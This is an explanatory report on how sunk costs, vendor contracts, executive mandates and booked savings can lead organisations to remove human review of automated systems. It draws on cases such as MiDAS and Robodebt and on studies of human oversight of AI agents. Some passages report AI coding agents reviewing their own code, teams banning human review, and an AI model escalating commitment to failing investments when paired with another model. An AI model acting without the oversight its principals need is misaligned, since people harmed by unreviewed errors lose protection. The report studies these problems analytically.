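# Sunk costs, vendor contracts and executive mandates as causes of premature AI autonomy

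## What is premature AI autonomy, and how could past commitments cause it?

Premature AI autonomy occurs when an organisation lets an automated system act without human review before the system is reliable enough to do so. At Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, for example, staff had to review accusations of benefit fraud under the old computer system, but from October 2013 a new system called MiDAS could handle the whole case alone. It searched the records, sent the claimant a questionnaire, allowed ten days for a reply and then issued a letter charging fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began to take money from wages and tax refunds. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 were handled entirely without human review.

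The agency stopped deciding cases automatically in August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017), and the state then reviewed past cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 fraud penalties that claimants had not appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that MiDAS had flagged and passed to an investigator. Most of the people cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state law has since barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification.

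### Authority, review and use

A system's authority is the set of actions it may take that have effect before any person approves them. MiDAS flagged suspicious claims in both groups of Michigan cases, and in the larger group it also had the authority to impose the penalty. Human review means a person checks an output and can change or stop it before it takes effect, so an appeal after the charge does not count. Autonomy is premature if an organisation grants authority while the expected loss from errors that review would have caught still exceeds the cost of review. This loss includes everyone's losses, such as those of a claimant whose wages the state seizes.

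Buying an AI system, using it and letting it act without review are separate decisions, but people often treat evidence about the first two as evidence about the third. A company can buy licences that nobody uses, or its staff can use a system every day and still review each output before it takes effect. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) similarly separates four questions about jobs: whether AI could do a task, whether a firm adopts it, whether the firm reassigns the task and whether anyone's employment changes.

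AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as changing code or issuing refunds. Those in use often have little authority to act on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems already in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, which does not rule out a person reading the code afterwards.

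Job titles and sign-off rules can overstate how much control people have. Banerjee and colleagues cite the economists Aghion and Tirole, who in 1997 distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and practical ability to shape the decision. A manager who approves every action by reflex keeps only formal authority.

### When review is worth its cost

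Review pays for itself when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review per case.

Suppose a company uses an agent to issue refunds, each error costs $500 in total, a reviewer catches 75% of errors, and reviewing one case costs $6.

| Error rate | Loss counted per error | Value of review per case | Removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $500 | $15.00 | Premature |
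| 1% | $500 | $3.75 | Justified |
| 4% | $150 (the company's 30% share) | $4.50 | Saves the company money, but is still premature |

The break-even error rate is 1.6% if the company counts the whole loss, and about 5.3% if it counts only the 30% it bears itself. At error rates between the two, the company gains by dismissing the reviewer, even though it and its customers together would be better off keeping the reviewer. The company has this incentive even without sunk costs, because others bear the remaining 70% of the loss.

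W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, proposed a version of this rule for factories in 1986 (Baudin, 2017). He said a factory should inspect every incoming part if the defective fraction exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one. His version assumes that the inspector catches every defect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption and derives the condition q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that an output is correct, r is the probability that an error remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. If e is the error rate (1 − q) and s is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, then r = e(1 − s), and the condition reduces to e × s × L > c, which is the test above.

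The hard part of this calculation is estimating the inputs, such as the share of errors caught. The Michigan figures allow a rough guess at that share if we assume that both groups of cases began with the same mix, 85 false accusations and 15 sound ones in every hundred, and that investigators kept all the sound ones. For false accusations to make up 44% of those that survived investigation, the investigators must have thrown out about 73 of the 85, or 86%. The true share could differ, since the agency may well have sent investigators a different kind of case.

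Reviewers can catch far fewer errors than the 75% in the refund example. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, traditionally asked its user to approve actions one by one, and users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests partway through a session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers in the refund example caught 13.6% of errors, review would be worth $2.72 a case at a 4% error rate, and the company could drop it without acting prematurely. A human adds even less if the automated check is already running, because the testers stopped only six commands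 that the check let through. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. The company also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that removing a reviewer must make things less safe.

Reviewers may also catch few errors because of how their oversight is set up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents overload overseers with material and approval requests, and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight needs. On this view, an organisation should consider better tools, training and rotation before removing reviewers who catch little. Better tools may not solve the problem, however. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*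 (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

The company also needs to measure the agent's error rate, and a good record over a few dozen cases is weak evidence that the rate is low enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through an example with a break-even rate of 0.85%, where an organisation would need 352 audited drafts in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. The same formula gives 186 cases for the refund agent, whose break-even rate is 1.6%. At $6 each, the audit would cost about $1,100, if auditors who miss nothing cost no more than ordinary reviewers. A company with thousands of refunds can easily afford that. But an agent with a true error rate of 1%, which is below break-even, would still have about an 85% chance of making at least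 one error in 186 cases and failing the audit. The company would then need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

The amount of human review a system needs depends heavily on how easy it is to pick out its doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system signals when it is wrong and whether a reader can trace its citations, instead of asking how accurate it is.

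The test also treats each case as independent, but an agent's early mistake can spoil its later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through unreviewed actions. Without this term, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, but including it can make partial review cheapest. In one example, the expected harm per unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it. The test would remove the reviewer altogether, while the best policy with the added term leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed.

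### Three routes from commitment to autonomy

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. The test doesn't include sunk costs, so they are no reason to keep or remove a reviewer. According to the sunk-cost account, managers let these costs influence them anyway and put more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. This pattern is known as escalation of commitment, and psychologists have studied it in experiments. But past commitments can also change factors that the test does include, such as the future cost of review, and in that case no one is necessarily reasoning badly.

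**Booked savings** are savings that an organisation enters in a budget or forecast before anyone has shown that the system meant to produce them works. They may lead to premature autonomy because managers meet the lower budget by cutting the staff who would have reviewed the system's output. If the system then makes more errors than the forecast assumed, too few people remain to check its output, and managers let it through. The order of events in Michigan fits this explanation. Bridge Michigan reported that the state's unemployment agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, a year before it installed MiDAS, and Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, lists the elimination of more than 400 jobs among the project's aims. The dates alone do not prove that expected savings drove the layoffs.

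Sunk costs could affect this chain of events once the errors come to light. By then the Michigan agency had spent $44.4 million and 26 months on MiDAS and had proclaimed it a success, so bringing investigators back meant conceding that the project had not delivered. But the agency would also have had to pay to hire and train new investigators, an expense it would have avoided by keeping the old ones. A manager who weighs that expense is considering a future cost rather than a sunk one.

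**Vendor contracts** lead to premature autonomy less directly. A buyer signs for several years, moves its data and procedures onto the vendor's system and lets the old process lapse. If faults then appear, leaving would mean exit fees, migration and retraining. These are switching costs, and a buyer is in vendor lock-in when they keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A sensible buyer counts switching costs, which lie in the future, but ignores fees already paid, which are sunk. Either could explain why a buyer keeps a faulty system, but not why it gives the system more autonomy, since a buyer who cannot leave can still keep its reviewers. Perhaps the buyer cannot cut the fee and so spends less on reviewers, or it feels bound to run more work through a system it has already paid for. The vendor can also widen a system's authority itself. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated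 approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, while letting customers choose otherwise. On Anthropic's own figures this change was not premature, but a customer could end up with more autonomy without having decided on it.

An **executive mandate** is an order or target from senior management that staff use a system, or use it at a set rate. Staff who must hit a usage target produce more output, reviewers fall behind, and people begin to approve work they have not read. The sunk cost here is mostly reputational, because an executive who has publicly backed the target may find it hard to accept that it is causing errors. Some mandates abolish review directly. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules of an AI team at the software company StrongDM, which forbid humans to write or review code. It also gives a yardstick of spending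 at least $1,000 a day per human engineer on AI tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), an outside developer's account, likewise describes a team in which nobody looks at the code. The ban on human review can be explained without any earlier spending. Whether it is premature depends on how many serious errors get past the automated test scenarios the team relies on.

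### Rival explanations

Organisations may also remove human review simply to save money on reviewers. Cost-cutting alone doesn't explain why they would do so prematurely, because an organisation that knew its error rate, paid for every loss and cared only about cost would lose money by removing review too soon. But it could still happen if the wages saved appear in this year's budget and the losses appear in another department's budget or next year's. Review is getting more expensive in software. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year at Meta, the average size of a code change landed by a human rose 106% and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours declined. If cost-cutting is the main cause of premature autonomy, reviewers should disappear first where review is most expensive, regardless of how much the organisation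 paid for the AI system.

The strongest rival explanation in the Michigan case is probably that other people bore the losses from the agency's mistakes. The agency even collected money from false accusations. Charette reports that its takings from fraud findings and fines rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, helped by a penalty of 400%. If this explains premature autonomy, organisations should bring back human review when they become liable for the harm. Michigan's agency did give up purely automated decisions under federal pressure and around the time claimants sued, which fits this explanation, although public outcry was growing too.

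Over-optimism causes premature autonomy by leading managers to underestimate the error rate. A manager who believes that the refund agent errs in 1% of cases, when the true figure is 4%, will remove the reviewer in good faith. Lijo tested a version of this on AI reviewers checking briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate. AI reviewers are not managers, but showing them the measured error rate would be the remedy for both. If optimism was the cause, seeing that rate should lead managers to restore review.

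If competition causes premature autonomy, we would expect organisations to drop review when their rivals speed up. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's product risk assessments, with most product teams getting an instant decision after filling in a questionnaire. NPR linked the change to a push for speed amid competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others, and a former executive warned that it would make harm to the outside world more likely. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Competition cannot explain the Michigan case, because the agency had no competitors. Where organisations do compete, the pressure may even justify removing a reviewer, since the delay caused by review is a real disadvantage.

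Unlike these rivals, the sunk-cost account predicts that organisations will grant more authority where they have spent more, even when future prospects are equal. That condition is hard to meet, because expensive systems may be better, and they tend to come with larger savings still to be had and higher costs of leaving, all of which are proper reasons to rely on them more. The Michigan agency's defence of MiDAS against internal warnings looks like escalation, but the agency would have had the same $69 million to protect if it had got the system for free. A cleaner test would compare two offices with the same system, error rate, review costs and contract terms, where one paid full price and the other paid nothing. If the office that paid removes its reviewers sooner, or is slower to bring them back after the same run of errors, sunk cost is part of the reason. A change of manager offers a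 similar check, because the successor inherits the system and its future costs but has no record of backing it.

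## Does money already spent make people persist with a failing project?

In many experiments, people are more likely to persist with something if they have already paid for it. But most of these experiments ask what people would do in an imaginary situation, and some studies of real decisions find small effects or none. People may also have a good reason to persist with a failing project, since a nearly finished project can be cheap to complete. Sunk costs could plausibly contribute to premature AI autonomy, but this research alone can't establish how often they do.

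### Experiments on responsibility and spending

The experiment that started this line of research varied who was responsible for a decision. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling income. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had become profitable while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

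Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups all averaged less than $10 million. The company had already spent the same $10 million in every group, so the amount spent can't explain the difference. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which people put more into their own bad choice to avoid admitting it was bad. On that view, an organisation could reduce the danger by having someone other than the buyer of an automated system decide how much authority the system gets.

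Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which people are responsible for a failing choice and observed no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the exercise to 365 people, a sample 50% larger than the original. Participants put more money into the successful division, whether or not they had made the first choice. However, this version omitted a step in which responsible participants wrote a short justification of that choice, and writing it may have strengthened the commitment of Staw's students. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support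 for the original result. Personal responsibility may well matter in some settings, but the effect is not reliable enough to assume that it adds several million dollars to a failing project.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the effect of the money itself by having Ohio University's theatre sell season tickets at three prices. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket paid $15, $13 or $8, assigned at random. All of them had said they wanted a ticket before they heard of any discount, so the three groups should have been equally keen on the plays. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used.

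| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used about a quarter more tickets than people who got a discount. This experiment resembles the ideal comparison between two offices with the same AI system, only one of which paid for it. But the evidence is fairly weak. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.07 to 0.08, just short of the usual standard for significance. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. A $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, which is odd because people with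 the larger discount had paid only $8 and so had far less to waste.

Arkes and Blumer found a much larger difference in a questionnaire about an aircraft company. Some students read that the company had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar, and that the project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of these 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had not yet started and could spend its last $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 out of 60 would have gone ahead. Arkes and Blumer worried that students might expect a $1 million plane to be shoddy, so they asked another group about spending $10 million from the start. Again, 10 out of 60 agreed.

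Even so, the comparison does not isolate the sunk cost. A company that had nearly finished could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. In the other versions, a company that had not started would pay $1 million for a $1 million plane or $10 million for a $10 million plane. Finishing was a better bargain than starting, even for someone who ignored the money already spent. A cleaner version would offer the same plane for the same remaining cost and vary only how much the company had already paid.

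The same scenario also suggests that spending can affect people's forecasts. On average, students who read about the nearly finished plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among those who read about a plane nobody had started. The better bargain may explain part of this gap too. But if spending does make people more hopeful, over-optimism and sunk costs partly overlap as explanations of premature autonomy. A manager might underestimate an AI agent's error rate partly because the company has already paid for the agent.

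### Why would past spending matter?

Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, a theory of choice in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose losing x dollars feels as bad as √x, and travelling to a football game through a snowstorm is as unpleasant as losing $16. If the game gives 4 units of enjoyment, someone with a free ticket doesn't care whether they go, because 4 − √16 = 0. Someone who paid $9 for the ticket feels a loss of √9 = 3 if they stay at home. If they go, they feel 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1, which is better than −3. The $9 is gone either way, but it makes the storm easier to bear because the person counts the ticket and the storm as one larger loss.

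People may also persist because stopping would feel like admitting they had wasted the money. Arkes tested this idea in three scenario studies in 1996, and the registered replication *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reproduced two of them. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason. This motive could lead a buyer to give an AI system more work than the buyer has budgeted reviewers to check.

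### How large is the effect on average?

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from research between 1976 and 2013 and found a moderate average effect of about 0.50 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, the average person with a high sunk cost would be more inclined to persist than about 69% of people with a low one or none. The results varied much more than chance would explain.

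Roth and colleagues found that sunk costs had an average effect of 0.58 on decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 on decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The difference was not statistically significant. The effect on use was strongest soon after payment, as in the theatre experiment, while the effect on further investment was greater when a long time had passed since the first investment.

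Running more work through an AI system because the licence is paid for is a decision about use, and paying for another round of repairs is a decision about an unfinished project. If the same pattern holds, a licence fee would encourage heavy use mainly in the months after each payment, and a system that takes years to build would become harder to abandon over time. Appointing managers with economic training might not help much, since Roth and colleagues found no reliable evidence that familiarity with economic decisions reduced the sunk-cost effect.

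The average may be a poor guide to behaviour at work, because most of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios. Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect in a task that measured their behaviour. In a computer treasure hunt by Friedman and colleagues, most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. But researchers have reported the bias in online penny auctions, where every bidder pays their last bid even if they lose. Roth and colleagues also found larger effects in surveys and field studies of unfinished projects than in scenario experiments. That could be because real stakes make the bias worse, or because real projects offer more good reasons to continue.

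Money already spent is also only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) uses meta-analysis to compare the many causes that researchers have proposed and the theories behind them, and Roth and colleagues cite it for this point. An organisation that keeps expanding a faulty system might therefore be doing so for reasons that have little to do with the purchase price.

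### What happens when the decisions are real?

Basketball offers an unusually good test, because coaches repeatedly decide how much to use players whose cost is already sunk. National Basketball Association (NBA) teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft. Players picked early get higher salaries, and picking one means giving up the chance to take someone else. Once the season starts, a coach who wants to win should ignore salary and draft position and play whoever performs best.

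Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that players drafted earlier got more playing time than their performance seemed to justify. According to Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, each place higher in the draft brought a player 22.8 extra minutes in his second season. The difference between the first pick and the twenty-ninth was therefore about 638 minutes, or 16% of a season's regulation time. By the fifth season, the advantage had fallen to 13.8 minutes per place.

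But teams might have good reasons to favour early picks. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, tested several of them with data on 229 players from later drafts. Weak teams get the earliest picks, so their new players may have worse substitutes. Early picks may also have talent that recent statistics don't capture, or attract fans who buy tickets. Camerer and Weber accounted for the quality of each player's backup, an expert's ranking before the draft and, as a measure of popularity, the price of the player's trading card. The effect of draft position remained, though they had expected it to disappear, but it was about half as strong and lasted only for the first few years of a player's career.

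Leeds and colleagues used a different method and found little or no effect. Under rules introduced in 1995, first-round picks receive guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round picks often have no guarantee. The last few first-round picks should be about as good as the first few second-round picks, so a sudden jump in playing time at the boundary would suggest that the guaranteed money mattered. They found no clear jump there, or between the very early "lottery" picks and the rest of the first round. Their method would miss an effect that grew gradually with each draft place. Still, the lack of a jump is striking because teams also have a sensible reason to play someone they have to pay anyway.

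Salary may matter more than draft position, which people can forget over time. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes research which found that when two players performed equally well, the higher-paid one got slightly more playing time. A high salary could reflect qualities that the performance measure missed, so the finding isn't decisive evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

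Sunk costs may influence decisions about an AI system's authority more than they influence decisions about basketball players, but the basketball studies did not test this. Camerer and Weber argue that irrational escalation usually needs conditions that are mostly absent in basketball, such as uncertainty about future costs and benefits, or managers who would expose their own mistake by stopping. Everyone can see how a basketball player performs, but an organisation may not know how often its AI system is wrong, especially if nobody checks the outputs. The manager who bought the system may also control the reports about it.

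Camerer and Weber also discuss a study of banks, which found that write-offs of bad loans were correlated with changes of management. This fits the idea that new managers find it easier to give up on someone else's mistake. However, the new managers may have had a lower opinion of the loans from the start. Similarly, a new manager who restores human review of an AI system could be doing so because they judge its reliability differently, rather than because they are free of an earlier commitment.

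*Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) reports a field experiment in Zambia that avoids much of this ambiguity. The researchers sold a water-treatment solution door to door at different prices. People who want a product more are usually willing to pay more for it, so a simple comparison of prices would confuse the effect of paying with the effect of wanting. The researchers therefore offered each household a price and, after the household agreed to buy, gave some of them a surprise discount, so that households that had accepted the same offer could pay different amounts. The researchers found no evidence that the price paid affected use, as Roth and colleagues also report.

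This experiment was much larger than the theatre study, so it deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether paying more makes people use a product more. It is weaker evidence about executives who have staked their reputation on an expensive system, because a household that bought a cheap bottle of water treatment had no public promise to defend and could stop using it without telling anyone.

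### When is it sensible to persist?

Persisting with a bad investment is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a system, needs another $1 million to finish it and expects the finished system to be worth $3 million. The company should finish because it will lose $8 million overall if it does and $10 million if it stops, although starting the project was a mistake. To show that sunk costs caused a mistake, a researcher would have to show that the remaining costs exceeded the remaining benefits when the company decided to continue.

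*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives further reasons why a rational person might appear to care about sunk costs. Leeds and colleagues summarise three of them. Past spending can contain information about what a project will bring in, affect the decision-maker's reputation, and leave too little money for any alternative.

The argument about information is strongest when people know little else. A high price may suggest a system is good, so a company might reasonably trust an expensive AI agent more than a cheap one before testing either. Once the company has measured both agents' error rates on its own cases, the price should carry little weight. If managers keep granting more authority to the expensive agent after seeing equal error rates, information about quality no longer convincingly explains their choice. Price may also have affected judgments of quality in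 the theatre experiment, because some buyers could have taken the surprise discount as a sign that the plays were not very good.

Persisting with a failing project can make sense for a manager's reputation even if it harms the organisation. Partners may be more willing to invest alongside someone known to finish projects. Managers may also continue a project to hide a poor decision. Umphres (2020) reports experiments with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they put in more after an earlier investment. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A manager who expects this reaction has a personal incentive to defend an AI system, whether or not they feel attached to the money already spent. Staw's self-justification and this kind of reputation management can produce the same behaviour, but if managers were purely calculating,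 changing how the organisation rewards them would affect only the reputation management.

An organisation that has spent most of its budget on an AI system may be unable to afford a replacement or enough human reviewers. Letting the system act alone on some cases might then be the least bad option within the remaining budget. Past spending could therefore cause premature autonomy even if no one commits the sunk-cost fallacy. In this case, more money for reviewers would help, but training managers to ignore sunk costs would not.

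### Why do IT projects keep going?

Decisions about IT projects are more like the decisions that lead to AI autonomy, but researchers can seldom vary a project's sunk costs at random. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed information-systems auditors. Their results suggested that 30% to 40% of information-systems projects involve some escalation, and that these projects turn out worse than others. However, auditors who know that a project ended badly may be quicker to describe earlier persistence as a mistake.

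The survey also compared several theories of why projects escalate. The completion effect, a tendency to push on more strongly as the end of a project seems near, was the best at distinguishing escalated projects from the rest. It correctly classified more than 70% of both groups. This effect is hard to separate from sunk cost, because a nearly finished project has usually used most of its budget. If an organisation treats removing an AI system's reviewers as the final milestone, managers might rush to reach it even if they care little about how much they have spent.

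Roth and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Vetter and colleagues in which sunk costs made decision-makers more likely to stick with earlier decisions to outsource IT. This finding partly supports the claim that vendor contracts can cause premature AI autonomy, but it doesn't show that keeping a supplier leads organizations to cut human review.

Large cost overruns have causes other than escalation, though they can look like evidence of it. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) analysed 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* and found that overruns follow a power law, with most fairly small and a few enormous. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given overrun falls by the same factor each time the overrun doubles. If that factor were four, overruns above 400% would be a quarter as common as those above 200%, and overruns above 800% would be a quarter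 as common as those above 400%. Extreme overruns would be far rarer under a normal distribution, the bell curve that managers often assume.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these extremes arise because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. They used a computer simulation to show how a problem in one component can spread to others and cause a chain of extra costs. This can happen even if no manager continues a project because of money already spent. The sizes of the overruns therefore can't show how often sunk costs distort decisions, though managers of a project that overruns badly have more occasions to decide whether to continue.

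Managers may also continue because they have not heard how badly a project is going. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers about the reports they gave to their superiors. The project managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and the bias was about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. These figures are self-reported, so they depend on what the project managers were willing to admit.

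Decision-makers may ignore or overrule a report of bad news, even an accurate one. Researchers call this the deaf effect. In a laboratory experiment, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*) found that people were more willing to continue a project if the person who warned them lacked credibility. The experiment does not show how often real executives dismiss a sound warning because of money already spent. They may also dismiss one because they fear the political consequences of stopping or disagree with the person who gave it.

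Concealing errors is an especially serious problem with automated systems because a manager who doesn't hear about them may remove reviewers who are still worth their cost. The organisation then loses one of its best sources of information about further errors. Sunk costs could contribute by making staff afraid to criticise an expensive project, but staff might be just as afraid to criticise a cheap project that their chief executive likes. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how staff report errors in expensive and cheap systems that have the same executive support.

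### Do language models escalate too?

Organisations can also ask AI models whether to continue a project, so it matters whether the models share this bias. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials based on Staw's investment exercise. The version tested dates from April 2025 and is now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current models.

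When o4-mini decided alone, it did the opposite of what Staw's students did. It gave its own earlier choice an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million after bad results and $14.41 million after good ones. When a predecessor had made the choice, the averages were $5.18 million and $14.19 million, so being responsible for a failure slightly reduced the amount the model gave. However, the prompts used Staw's story and set the two decisions in 1967 and 1972. The model may have recognised a famous test of bias from its training data, in which case it might behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

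In another study, o4-mini advised a vice-president on where to invest. When a division had done badly, the model never supported putting more money into it, but it supported moving money elsewhere in only 12.6% of cases. When a division had done well, it supported moving money away from it 85.8% of the time. The model avoided escalation, but this doesn't seem like good investment advice.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed a failing investment. When one copy had the final say and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials. When they decided together as peers, they escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials. Barkett and colleagues warn that several AI agents may reinforce each other's mistakes instead of correcting them. However, the published results contain an error. The average shares of money reported for the two arrangements are 0.462 and 0.992, identical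 to the escalation rates, and they can't combine to give the reported overall average of 0.487. The study of pairs also classified each trial as escalation or not, while the study of single models reported dollar amounts, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from having two models.

In the fourth study, o4-mini put an average of 69% of a $50 million budget into a failing division. The prompt strongly encouraged this. It told the model to play a vice-president who had championed the division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, feared for their job, was going through a divorce and had to pay for a child's college education. Someone in that position could have selfish reasons to support the division, even if they ignored everything the company had already spent. The study also had no comparison group with the same prompt but no history of investment, so although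 it shows that o4-mini could play this role, it doesn't show that sunk costs drove the model's choices.

A company that wants AI agents to decide whether a faulty system should keep its authority could run a better test on its current models. It could give single agents and pairs of agents the same error rates and future costs, tell only some of them that the company had already spent millions on the system, and check whether those agents recommended more authority for it than the others did.

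## What happens when savings are booked before the automation works?

If an organisation books the savings from automation before the system works, it may no longer have the money or staff to review the system's decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme gives the clearest evidence, because its savings forecast depended on pursuing far more cases than staff could check. The evidence is weaker for Michigan's MiDAS. Canada's Phoenix pay system mainly shows how hard it is to delay a launch once many of the people who ran the old system have left. These failures had other causes too, and in Australia the concealment of legal problems probably mattered as much as the booked savings.

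### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt was an Australian government programme to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients declared income every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings, but an employer's figure could cover a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights it covered.

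Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits. They truthfully declare zero income in each of those 13 fortnights. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those on benefits. The person appears to have hidden A$6,500. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$2,860 for a person who owes nothing.

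These errors don't cancel out. Averaging also understates this person's pay by A$500 in each working fortnight, but they weren't claiming benefits then, so they get nothing back. For someone on benefits all year with irregular earnings, averaging can make the debt either too large or too small. Averaging is reliable only if pay is steady and the employer gives the right dates.

Officials had used income averaging for decades before Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, compliance officers averaged a recipient's income only after they had questioned the recipient and the employer and still lacked the details. This apparently led to few overestimates or complaints. Robodebt made averaging the default and removed the officer who decided when it was appropriate.

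### From backlog to budget measure

The scheme began as a response to a backlog. In November 2014, staff at the Department of Human Services noted that 260,000 people had income discrepancies for the latest financial year, but the department could review only about 30,000 of the riskiest cases. It also had 866,857 unreviewed discrepancies from three earlier years. On 12 November, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity, wrote that the savings from pursuing them would "likely approach $1b" over four years. The department had not yet run a pilot or received legal advice on income averaging.

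Early internal analysis should have prompted caution. Staff applied averaging to cases from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of them. A planning document from December recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. Some of the forecast savings may therefore have come from the calculation method rather than from money people really owed.

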